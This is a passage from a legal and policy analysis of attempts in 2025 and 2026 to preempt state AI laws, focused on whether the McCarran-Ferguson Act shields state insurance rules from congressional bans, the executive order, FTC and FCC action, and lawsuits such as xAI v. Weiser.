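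The margin of the Senate vote exaggerates the opposition to federal preemption. Cruz himself voted to strike the ban, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025), Nicole Alvarez of the Center for American Progress attributes the defeat to poor drafting and the constraints of a budget bill, and points out that most senators had not rejected the idea itself. The NAIC took some of the credit in Route Fifty's *Stopping federal moratorium empowers states to continue robust, tailored AI oversight* (2025), but it was one of many opponents. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* lists 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among them. Blackburn's main concerns were children and recording artists.

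House members revived the idea in September as a separate bill. AIP's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act of 2025* (2025) describes the bill as a temporary moratorium on certain state laws. In mid-November, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, and President Trump endorsed the idea the next day. Outside the budget process, preemption would have needed 60 votes in the Senate, and this attempt also failed.

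### The case for one national rule

Supporters of the ban argued that companies could not reasonably follow a different set of AI rules in each state. Frazier and Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states. If New York and Illinois both passed their pending bills on AI developers, they wrote, a laboratory would face separate reporting rules and regular outside audits, and small companies would find the cost hardest to bear. They also cited precedents, including Congress's 1998 limits on state taxes on internet access, which it did not replace with a federal tax.

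Representative Jay Obernolte of California told a committee that much AI use is "obviously interstate commerce," according to S&P Global. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, also backed the pause, although it would have blocked his state's first AI act.

The number of bills is weak evidence of a burden, because most bills never pass. Alvarez notes that few state protections had taken effect, and that the internet tax law covered one well-defined activity while the AI ban extended to hiring, health care, housing and elections. She would accept some preemption if Congress first set minimum federal standards. The House ban set no federal standard for AI, so it would have created uniformity mainly by removing state rules.

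The argument for uniformity is much weaker for insurers than for AI laboratories, because insurers already file their rates and policy forms state by state and would still have to under the ban. The fact that AI is interstate commerce does not strengthen the argument, because Congress returned insurance regulation to the states within a year of the Supreme Court's 1944 ruling that insurance was interstate commerce.

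### What counts as a generally applicable law

Supporters also reassured critics that states could still enforce their ordinary laws against AI companies. How far states could do so depended on the phrase "generally applicable," and experts disagreed about what it meant. In *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, Bullock (2025) concludes that we can be sure only that such a law does not single out AI. He found no court decision that settles harder cases such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which legislators passed in 2024 because of AI but which forbids copying a musician's voice with any technology.

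Frazier and Thierer advised states to write technology-neutral laws. For example, they suggested replacing a rule on AI discrimination in lending with one for "all automated decision-making systems" that lenders use. But the ban explicitly covered automated decision systems, so it would have blocked their rule too. To qualify as generally applicable, the rule would also have had to cover loan officers who decide by hand or with tools outside the ban's definition.

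Steve Elkins, the Minnesota legislator who wrote his state's privacy law, made a similar point in IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers*. He expected to lose the law's provisions on profiling consumers even though they never mention AI, because profiling can use anything from simple regression to neural networks. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, gave a weaker example in the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*. She predicted that the ban would void old state laws on robocalls, but a machine that only dials a list of numbers doesn't score or classify anyone.

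The Blackburn compromise made the phrase harder to apply. It exempted generally applicable laws, including those on child safety and on a person's voice or likeness, as long as they addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden." Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, argued that the ELVIS Act would probably fail this test, since AI companies bear nearly all of its burden. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued instead that the wording only clarified an existing exemption, and predicted that states would stretch it to regulate AI under another name. Both predictions are plausible, and either outcome would have led to many lawsuits.

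The burden test could have weakened even the oldest insurance statutes. The ban on unfairly discriminatory rates applies whether an actuary calculates a rate by hand or a machine-learning model produces it. But an insurer has to do much more work to show that a complex model complies, and its lawyers could have argued that this burden was disproportionate.

### The insurance objection

The NAIC raised the McCarran-Ferguson Act in a footnote to its June 2025 letter to Senate leaders. It argued that the ban was a general federal law that did not specifically address insurance, and that it would "seemingly" invalidate, impair or supersede state laws on insurers' use of AI. On that reading, the state laws would prevail and the ban would not apply to the business of insurance.

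The letter cited no court decision and said the result would be "legal ambiguity" until the courts ruled. The NAIC asked Congress to drop the ban or explicitly exempt AI in the business of insurance. In a December 4 letter, sent during the fight over the defense bill, it repeated the footnote almost word for word and asked for an exemption "at minimum." The NAIC thus treated the 1945 statute as a fallback to explicit protection in the new bill.

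On June 16, PIA (2025), a trade association of insurance agents, also urged Senate leaders to reject the ban. Its chief executive, Mike Skiados, said the 1945 Act had codified the industry's exemption from "most federal regulation." This overstates the exemption, since federal labor, tax and securities laws all apply to insurers. Legislators adopted a more careful version of this claim in NCOIL's *Resolution Affirming U.S. State-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2026), which says that a federal law preempts state insurance law only if it specifically relates to the business of insurance.

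Technology firms' support for an insurance exemption is more surprising, because companies that sell software to insurers in many states would seem to gain most from a ban. The American InsurTech Council, a policy group for insurance technology, asked Congress to exempt insurance AI from any limit on state rules, according to ThinkAdvisor. Scott Harrison, a principal at the council, argued that a badly designed limit could disrupt the insurance framework and leave dangerous gaps in it. One group's position does not show what every vendor wanted, but it suggests that some firms preferred regulators they knew to ten years of lawsuits over a vague federal ban.

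*Regulating the Robots*, a column in the insurance trade magazine Rough Notes, said the NAIC's letter relied on "legend and lore rather than history and law." It adds that the McCarran-Ferguson bill was itself known as "The Moratorium Bill" because it suspended the antitrust laws for insurers.

### Where the argument could fail

The NAIC's argument fits the House text well because the ban never mentioned insurance and would have invalidated state rules in the sense used in *Humana*. A differently worded ban could be harder to resist.

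Congress might, for example, begin the ban with "notwithstanding any other provision of law." In *Cisneros v. Alpine Ridge Group* (1993), the Supreme Court treated such a phrase as a clear sign that Congress wants a new provision to override conflicting ones. An AI developer would argue that section 1012(b) is one of the conflicting provisions. A state would reply that there is no conflict, because section 1012(b) is a rule for interpreting the ban, and that the rule requires a specific connection to insurance, which a general phrase about other laws lacks. The state has the better argument from the text, but the developer has a realistic chance of winning because *Dorsey* allows implied departures from such statutes. Congress could remove the doubt by naming the McCarran-Ferguson Act in the ban, as it did when it repealed health insurers' antitrust exemption.

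Under *Barnett*, a ban that merely listed insurance among the industries it covered would probably displace state insurance rules. A partial exemption would be risky for the states too. If Congress exempted state rules on insurance rates but not those on claims software, the ban would draw a line within the insurance business, and a commissioner could hardly claim that it did not specifically relate to that business. The NAIC needs an exemption that covers the whole business of insurance, since a narrow one could leave some state rules worse off than a ban that did not mention insurance at all.

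Putting a ban in a huge bill creates another difficulty. The test in section 1012(b) is whether "such Act" specifically relates to the business of insurance, and H.R. 1 also changed the federal subsidies for health insurance premiums. A company might therefore argue that the whole act met the test. A court would more likely look only at the section on AI, because Congress was not thinking about car insurance rates when it rewrote health subsidies. Still, the states would not face this argument if the ban were in a separate bill.

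Regulatory guidance is less secure than a statute because section 1012(b) protects a "law enacted by any State" and NAIC's *AI Issue Brief* describes the guidance as interpretive. Colorado's regulations are more secure because the 2021 statute orders the commissioner to write them, so a ban on enforcing them would also impair the statute. The House ban applied only to a "law or regulation," however, so it might not reach a bulletin if a bulletin is neither. A state would fare worst if a court read "regulation" broadly enough to cover the bulletin but "law enacted" too narrowly to protect it.

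Congress could not bind its successors in 1945, and *What Trump Order Limiting State AI Regs Means for Insurers* acknowledges that nothing prevents Congress from acting now. It is unsettled how explicit Congress must be. A federal law does not escape section 1012(b) merely because it was passed later, as the cases on the Fair Housing Act and RICO show.

The NAIC's letters could complicate the answer, because in them it told congressional leaders that the ban would reach insurance and asked for an exemption. Had Congress passed the ban unchanged, an AI developer could have argued that any effect on insurance was deliberate, so the concern in *Barnett* about accidental effects did not apply. The states could have answered that Congress had been warned that courts would read the ban to spare insurance and chose not to add words that would change that reading. Courts seldom give much weight to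 what Congress declined to do, so the ban's wording would probably still have decided the case.

The Senate version raised a different problem because it relied partly on broadband funding. A commissioner sued by an insurer could have invoked section 1012(b) in the usual way. But if the Commerce Department withdrew a broadband grant, it could have argued that it had not superseded any state law, only enforced a funding condition that the state was free to refuse. The state could have answered that the pause, read in light of section 1012(b), did not cover insurance laws, so the state had not violated the condition. If a court agreed with the department, the state could have kept its insurance rule but lost its broadband money.

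### Six state rules under the House ban

The table applies the House text to six rules that might bind the same insurer. It treats the exception for generally applicable law as separate from the others, which gives the ban's supporters the benefit of the doubt. It also assumes Colorado has finished a rule requiring insurers to test their pricing models for discrimination.

| State rule | Do the ban's own exceptions save it? | If not, does the McCarran-Ferguson Act? | Likely result |
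|---|---|---|---|
| Statute against unfairly discriminatory rates | Yes, as generally applicable law | Not needed, but it would | Survives |
| NAIC bulletin on AI programs | No, because it is about AI | Doubtful, because it interprets law | Uncertain; the statutes behind it survive |
| Colorado testing rule for pricing models | No, because it covers only algorithms and outside data | Probably | Survives only because of the Act |
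| Law requiring a clinician, not software, to deny care | No, unless a violation is a crime | Probably | Usually survives only because of the Act |
| General law on AI hiring tools, applied to an insurer | No | No | Falls |
| General law requiring chatbots to identify themselves, applied to an insurer's marketing | No | No, unless the rule is part of insurance law | Falls |

The reservation clearly changes the result for the testing rule and the claim-review law. Both concern the insurer's dealings with its policyholders, which *Fabe* placed at the center of the business of insurance. The testing rule concerns the price, and the claim-review law concerns payment of claims. The ban would preempt state rules with the same design in other industries. A Colorado rule requiring mortgage lenders to test their models would have no similar defense, even if it copied the insurance rule word for word.

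The House text's exception for crimes might have saved part of Senate Bill 1120, California's claim-review law, even without the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945. Half of the bill is in the state's statute on managed care plans, and a willful violation of that statute is a crime. The exception protected such a provision "to the extent that" its violation carries a criminal penalty, so a court might have allowed prosecutions and blocked civil enforcement. The Senate dropped the exception, which would have left California to rely on the McCarran-Ferguson Act.

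The Act is a backup defense for the unfair-discrimination statute. If a court read the three conditions in the House text literally, or if Congress adopted the burden test from the Blackburn compromise, the state could argue under the Act that a statute on insurance rates survives even if it is not generally applicable.

The hiring rule fails both tests. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a review of the proposals written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) rates an Illinois law on AI in employment as likely to be void under the ban. The law forbids employers to use AI in a way that causes discrimination and requires them to tell employees when they use it. If the law were void, an insurance company in Illinois would no longer have to give that notice. The state's older law against employment discrimination would still protect its job applicants,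 but they would find it harder to learn that software had rejected them.

Haykel also expects the ban to void a Utah law that requires some businesses to disclose when a customer is dealing with generative AI. The law applies across industries, so insurers and retailers alike would be free of the requirement. If Utah put the same requirement into its rules on insurance advertising, the state could defend it by citing *SEC v. National Securities*, which counts the selling and advertising of policies as part of the business of insurance. An insurer would then have to disclose its chatbot while a retailer would not, even if both used the same model.

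## December 2025 to late 2026: the executive order, the agencies and the courts

Congress refused twice in 2025 to block state AI laws, so President Trump used his existing powers. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on December 11, 2025, directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court, withhold grants from states that have them, and look for existing federal law that might override them. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), does not mention insurance. Almost a year later, the Justice Department had joined one lawsuit against a state and filed a statement in another, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had proposed a policy statement. No court had overturned a state AI law as a result.

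### What an order can do by itself

Sullivan & Cromwell told state insurance legislators in July 2026 that the order could not preempt state law and was "precatory," meaning it expresses a wish. The order's practical effect depends on what the agencies can do under existing federal statutes.

Carlton Fields' *AI Executive Order Calls for Changes, But the Need for Good Governance*, a law-firm commentary, points out that the McCarran-Ferguson Act does not apply to the executive order, because section 1012(b) restrains only acts of Congress. This probably matters less to the states than it seems, because the order itself displaces no law. When an agency acts on the order, any power it has to displace state law comes from a statute, and section 1012(b) requires courts to read that statute as sparing state insurance rules. The exception is foreign affairs, as in *Garamendi*, but Trump's order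 carries out no agreement with another country.

The NAIC still objected, expressing "deep concern" within days, as the Eversheds Sutherland lawyers reported on JD Supra. It warned that legal uncertainty could delay business decisions, deter investment and postpone consumer protections, and it asked the administration to affirm state regulation of AI in insurance. NCOIL, the legislators' organization, was "greatly disturbed." Its April 2026 resolution called the order "constitutionally questionable" and encouraged states to keep legislating on insurers' use of AI while coordinating their rules. The NAIC kept developing its examination tool. *What Trump Order Limiting State AI Regs Means for Insurers* concluded that the order should have no direct effect on insurance regulation and that the real concern was Congress.

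Section 8 of the order directs two White House advisers to draft a legislative proposal that would preempt conflicting state AI laws but spare otherwise lawful ones on child safety, data centers, and states' own purchase and use of AI. The list of exceptions allows for "other topics" but does not name insurance, so it also lacks the exemption that the NAIC had requested from Congress. The White House published its legislative framework on March 20, 2026, and Congress had not enacted it by late November.

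### The missing list and the broadband money

Section 4 of the executive order gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. Sullivan & Cromwell had found no list as of mid-July, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a late-November review of the year's federal actions, doesn't mention one.

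At a minimum, the department must list laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" or that force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. Colorado's 2021 insurance statute is a plausible candidate, because an insurer may have to change a pricing model that produces racial disparities. Colorado could answer that the statute reaches only disparities beyond what losses and costs justify, and that a price above a group's expected cost is not a truthful output. The NAIC's bulletin is a less likely target because it only encourages testing for bias. Listing would not affect a law's validity, so section 1012(b) would have nothing to block, but the state could lose funding.

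The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program, which the Senate's version of the 2025 ban also put at risk. Section 5 makes states with listed laws ineligible, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law," for the program's "non-deployment" funds, which pay for things other than building networks. Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) puts the amount at up to $21 billion. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, was supposed to announce the AI condition in March but did not. *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the agency also missed several dates for general guidance on the money and indicated in September that more guidance was not coming soon. So no state had lost this money over an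 AI law, but the states could not plan how to spend it.

A dispute over other California rules suggests how such a condition would work. The state had until November 1, 2026, to accept a $1.42 billion broadband grant. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) reported that accepting it would bar the state from enforcing its internet regulations for 14 years. California took the money but insisted that it still wanted to enforce its rules on net neutrality and on phone companies' duty to serve every customer in their area, according to *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026). The agency did not give way, according to the title of Neenan's *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (2026).

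Section 1012(b) probably would not protect a state from a similar condition on its insurance rules. The state could refuse the money and keep its rule, as it could have under the Senate's version of the 2025 ban. The closest precedent is *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), in which the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. The Twenty-first Amendment gives states wide control over alcohol, and the Court upheld the condition even while assuming that Congress could not have set the drinking age directly. Section 1012(b) is only a statute, so it is unlikely to give states more protection from funding conditions than the amendment did.

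States have better arguments based on the broadband program itself. In *Dole*, Congress wrote the condition into a statute. The Court also requires such conditions to be unambiguous and related to the purpose of the spending. Congress created the broadband program in 2021 without mentioning state AI laws. The statute lets the agency approve any use of the money it finds necessary for the program's goals, but deciding what states may buy is different from deciding which laws they may enforce. It is also hard to see how a rule on car insurance prices affects rural internet service. The order tries to supply the connection by requiring the agency to explain how fragmented AI rules threaten broadband.

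A state could then make a more modest argument under section 1012(b), that courts should not read a vaguely worded broadband statute as letting an agency pay states to suspend their insurance laws. This argument is untested, and Congress could defeat it by writing the condition into the statute.

The order also directs every agency to review its discretionary grants. Where possible, agencies are to require states with conflicting AI laws to sign a binding agreement not to enforce them while the grant lasts. A state that signed would keep its insurance statute but could not enforce it during that time, and the McCarran-Ferguson Act would be little help because the state had agreed. A California governor who signed might not be able to bind the insurance commissioner, who enforces the state's insurance law and is elected separately.

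### The communications and trade commissions

Section 6 directs the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The deadline is 90 days after Commerce publishes its list, which it has not yet done. The FCC had already raised the preemption of state AI policy in a separate proceeding on wired networks. The privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and several state attorneys general filed comments in that proceeding in December 2025.

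The reservation should stop an FCC standard from displacing state insurance rules, because the agency's power comes from the Communications Act, which does not specifically relate to insurance. Colorado, for example, could still require insurers to file signed reports on their models. The reservation would not protect a general disclosure law for AI laboratories, such as California's SB 53.

The FTC got further. Section 7 directed it to explain when its statute against unfair and deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to "the truthful outputs of AI models." On July 1, 2026, nearly four months late, the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Broadband Breakfast still described it as a proposal on November 29.

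The FTC bases its theory on what customers expect. It considers that a company may be engaging in deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act if it markets an AI system as accurate but secretly steers its answers toward an ideological goal, even to obey a state law. Under this theory, a state law that requires such steering conflicts with federal law. In announcing the draft, the FTC (2026) used Colorado's AI Act as its example and described such a law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation of AI* (2026), the theory covers changes that companies make to avoid liability for disparate impact, which the Colorado and New York insurance rules also address.

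In the draft text that Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reproduces, the commission accepts, with conditions, that a company may be able to avoid deceiving people by describing its model's aims truthfully. This is a weak point, because if disclosure is enough, a company can adjust its model as the state requires, tell customers so, and obey both the state law and the FTC Act. The commission would then have to show that the state law obstructs the purpose of the FTC Act, which is difficult when nobody has been misled.

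In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), EPIC argues that only Congress can preempt state AI laws, that it has declined to do so, and that an agency cannot do so through a policy statement. EPIC also argues that a company does not deceive consumers by obeying a law that protects them, and that breaking such a law is more likely to be deceptive. It sees the draft as a threat meant to discourage compliance with state laws. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, commented with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future. It added a First Amendment objection because the commission would be judging which AI outputs were accurate enough.

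EPIC is right that a policy statement cannot preempt state law, but the commission claims that the FTC Act, which Congress did pass, already overrides these state laws. A court would have to interpret the act for itself and would give the statement little weight. The objection that complying with the state laws is not deceptive challenges the theory itself and is harder for the commission to answer.

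Congress settled most of the question for insurance in 1945, when it barred the FTC Act from applying to any insurance business that state law regulates. In *FTC v. National Casualty* (1958), the Supreme Court held that state statutes against unfair insurance advertising, backed by enforcement powers, were enough to keep the commission out. The Court rejected the commission's argument that general bans did not count until state officials had worked out detailed standards. A state that forbids unfairly discriminatory rates and supervises insurers' pricing therefore seems to be protected even if it has no AI rule.

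The commission would have more freedom with an insurer's software vendor. Under *Royal Drug*, a contract between an insurer and an outside supplier is probably not the business of insurance, so the commission could pursue a vendor that misled insurers about how its pricing model worked. But an insurer that ordered a model adjusted to meet Colorado's rule would know about the adjustment, so it probably would not be misled. The commission could also apply its theory to an insurer's hiring software, as it could to any employer's.

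### The task force and *x.AI v. Weiser*

Section 3 created the AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The attorney general chairs it, and its members come from senior offices, including the solicitor general's, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*. In November 2026 the department formed a separate task force to coordinate its own enforcement in cases involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

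The order suggests three grounds for suing: that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful. The first should fail against a true insurance law because of *Western and Southern*, and section 1012(b) blocks most versions of the second. The third includes violations of the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, which the McCarran-Ferguson Act cannot waive, as *Ward* showed. The Justice Department based its first case on equal protection.

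Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on April 9, 2026, to block Senate Bill 24-205 before it took effect on June 30. The company claimed that the law violated the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, due process and equal protection, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026). The free-speech claim was the most distinctive. xAI said it had built its Grok chatbot to follow evidence and reason, and that the state wanted to embed its "preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems," as Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026) quotes the complaint.

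On April 24, the Justice Department moved to join the case with two equal protection arguments. It argued first that the duty to take reasonable care against disparate impact in effect required companies to discriminate, because a developer can prevent unequal outcomes between groups only by using race, sex and religion when it builds and runs a model. Second, it argued that an exemption for algorithms meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination allowed discrimination in one direction. The department relied on *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious college admissions. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues observed in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the department's announcement did not mention the task force.

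The court never ruled on the arguments. That same afternoon, Weiser and xAI filed an agreement that the state would not enforce the law for the time being. The judge approved it and let the department join within hours, and he suspended the deadlines in the case, according to Shaina Cole in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*. On May 14, Governor Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which removed the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the main target of the equal protection claim. A company could still argue in a different case that the new act's documentation rules compel speech.

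The lawsuit deserves only part of the credit, since Polis had already backed the 2025 federal pause even though it would have undercut the original act. But the suit gave the state more reason not to delay, and the federal government got much of what it wanted without having to prove its theory.

The second case went less well for xAI. Minnesota banned "nudification" tools, which turn images of clothed people into realistic nudes, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in July 2026 on First Amendment grounds. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, a brief from a government that is not a party to the case. On September 4, the judge refused to block the law, chiefly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue after the law was signed. According to AI Challenge Watch's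 *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge did not address whether xAI was likely to win on the merits, and the company appealed.

### Whether the equal protection argument would reach insurance rules

Neither suit involved an insurance law, but Sullivan & Cromwell warned legislators that insurance rules against disparate impact could face similar challenges. If one did, the state would have to defeat the equal protection claim on its merits.

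A court would apply its strictest review to a state law that made companies treat people differently by race. Measuring racial disparities does not do that, because when an insurer estimates customers' race to test a model, as New York expects, the estimate changes nobody's premium. New York also expects insurers to search for less discriminatory methods, which raises a harder question because an insurer may then choose between two models partly based on their racial results.

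In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because too few Black candidates had scored well enough. The Supreme Court held that this was racial discrimination under federal employment law, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable. An insurer that abandoned a working model over its racial results would be in a somewhat similar position. But the Court also said an employer may consider, before it gives a test, how to design it to be fair to every group. Under that distinction, New York's test before a model goes into use is on safer legal ground, but its annual search afterward may not be.

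A second precedent favors the states. In 2015, the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. It warned against remedies that impose racial targets or quotas and preferred race-neutral ones. An insurer can often use a race-neutral remedy, such as dropping a data source for every customer, so that two people with the same record still pay the same price. If courts accepted the Justice Department's first argument in full, the federal ban on disparate impact in housing would probably be invalid too.

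Colorado's insurance statute is easier to defend than the act that xAI challenged. It has no exemption for programs that promote diversity, so the department's second argument would not apply. The first argument would be weaker too. The department reasoned that in hiring and admissions one person's gain is another's loss. This is partly true of insurance, because an insurer that cuts one group's premiums may have to charge others more. But the Colorado statute requires the insurer to remove only the part of a group's premium that the group's costs do not explain. Other customers might pay more afterward, but only because they would lose a subsidy.

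The danger would increase if Colorado's unfinished testing rule capped the difference in average premiums between racial groups without allowing for differences in claims, because an insurer might then have to adjust prices by race to comply. Such a cap would come close to the quotas that the Court warned about in 2015 and would depart from the statute.

Most of the other insurance rules are less exposed. The governance requirements in Colorado's Regulation 10-1-1 do not make insurers treat any customer differently, so they could survive even if a court struck down the statute's disparate impact test. California's rule that a clinician must make denials does not involve race. Texas faces little risk because its insurance code does not cover disparate impact.

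A challenge would also need a willing plaintiff. The Justice Department entered the Colorado case only after xAI had sued. Insurers may be slower to sue a commissioner who licenses them and reviews their rates, but a customer whose premium rose after an insurer changed its model might not hesitate.

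## 2026: federal bills that separate building a model from using it

In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing almost any law about AI. The federal proposals of 2026 moved toward letting the federal government govern how companies build AI models and the states govern how people and businesses use them. Insurance commissioners would keep most of their power under this division, because insurers mostly use AI for work that the states already regulate. The hard cases are insurers that build their own models and vendors that sell models to insurers.

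### The White House framework and Senator Blackburn's draft

The legislative framework that the White House published in March mixed the new approach with the old one. It is a call to Congress, not a bill, according to *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* from CSET, a Georgetown University research center. The framework says states should not regulate AI development or penalize developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*. But it also asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens," as quoted in Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026), and to stop states from unduly burdening the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it.

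That last request would affect insurers. An actuary may lawfully set car premiums by hand, so an insurer could argue that Colorado's requirements for model inventories and signed reports burden its use of AI for a lawful activity. Colorado could answer that unfair discrimination is also illegal when premiums are set by hand, and that the reports only help the state find it. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Insurance is not among these exceptions.

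Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had led the 2025 vote to strike the ban, released her own draft two days before the White House framework. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) calls the draft the first legislative text for a federal AI framework. Unlike the 2025 ban, the draft included federal provisions on consumer safety, children, platform liability and intellectual property. The law firm Alston & Bird found that it generally reflected the White House's priorities but differed on copyright and developers' liability. The draft would also repeal Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability for their users' posts.

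### The state laws on frontier developers

If the federal government takes over the regulation of AI development, the state laws most at risk are those that cover only the companies training the most powerful models, which lawmakers call frontier developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York passed the RAISE Act, and Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows how similar the three laws are. They apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and concern catastrophic risks, such as a model that contributes to mass deaths or major property damage.

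Under all three laws, large developers must publish a document on how they assess and limit such risks. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat offenders in New York and Illinois. Only Illinois requires outside audits.

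Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, doubts that states can make these duties meaningful. A company can satisfy SB 53 with a document that ticks the required boxes, and Bullock cites xAI's cursory one as an example. Illinois lets developers choose and pay their own auditors and gives no agency express power to write detailed rules for those auditors, so he expects them to compete by being lenient. New York is somewhat better placed because the RAISE Act gives its Department of Financial Services some power to write rules. Bullock still thinks the department could not regulate California software companies as rigorously as the federal Commerce Department could.

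The same New York department regulates insurers and wrote the 2019 and 2024 circular letters on their use of outside data and AI. It therefore has authority over both the companies that build the largest models and the insurers that may use them. The McCarran-Ferguson Act still does not protect the RAISE Act, because under *SEC v. National Securities* protection depends on a law's purpose, not on who enforces it. The RAISE Act is meant to protect the public from catastrophes, not policyholders from their insurers. If Congress displaced the RAISE Act, the department would lose its authority over AI laboratories but keep its authority over insurers.

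The combination is less useful to insurance customers than it may appear, because a laboratory's report on whether its model could help someone build a weapon contains little information about whether the model's outputs are fair to claimants.

### The June draft and its critics

On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). It would have created federal versions of the state duties on frontier developers, along with federally licensed auditors. In return, it would have barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. The sponsors argued in an op-ed, quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that the most advanced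 systems are "built in one state and used in all 50."

The preemption clause spared state laws of general applicability, common-law remedies, and laws on anything that happens upon or after a model's deployment. It did not mention insurance. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the whole draft, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, uses the word only when it lists unemployment insurance among the policies that a report on displaced workers would consider. Unemployment insurance is a government benefit, so a court would be unlikely to conclude that this reference made the act specifically relate to the business of insurance.

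The draft defined development as everything a developer does to a model before deployment, including setting training objectives and deciding whether the model is ready for release. Anyone who fine-tuned a model, meaning trained it further for a particular purpose, counted as the developer of the result. An insurer that fine-tuned a laboratory's language model on its own claims files would therefore have been a developer.

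Lawyers disagreed about how much state law the draft would displace. DLA Piper expected many laws to survive, including those on companion chatbots. Bullock was less confident because no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating." He predicted that courts would look at what a state law does, regardless of its label. His main precedent is a 2012 Supreme Court decision on California slaughterhouses, in which the Court treated the state's ban on selling certain meat as a command to the slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, if a company could obey a state law on using AI only by retraining its model, the law would regulate development.

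Bullock concluded that the draft would almost certainly preempt the Texas AI act and Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, and might preempt laws on children's use of chatbots, such as Idaho's. His conclusion about Colorado seems too broad. A court could strike the documentation duties on developers but leave the notices that lenders and landlords must send when they use an AI tool, because the duty to send them arises after deployment. The meat statute's preemption clause was also broader than the draft's, as Bullock acknowledges, so the precedent may be weaker than he suggests.

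Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticized the separation between building a model and using it. Its *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* argues that only the developer can fix a biased model, because companies that merely deploy it have no access to its training data or internal settings. It also argues that most biased systems are not designed to discriminate, so the only proof may be in the developer's records.

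This argument is stronger for general-purpose models than for the pricing tools that insurers have used for years. An insurer can drop a vendor's score, give it less weight or have an employee review it. New York's test is based on outcomes, which an insurer can see in its own decisions without inspecting the model. But ARI is right that outcomes may not reveal causes. An insurer might find that a language model recommends smaller payments to one group of claimants and have no way to learn why. If the state could not regulate the laboratory and the laboratory would not help, the insurer might have to stop using the model.

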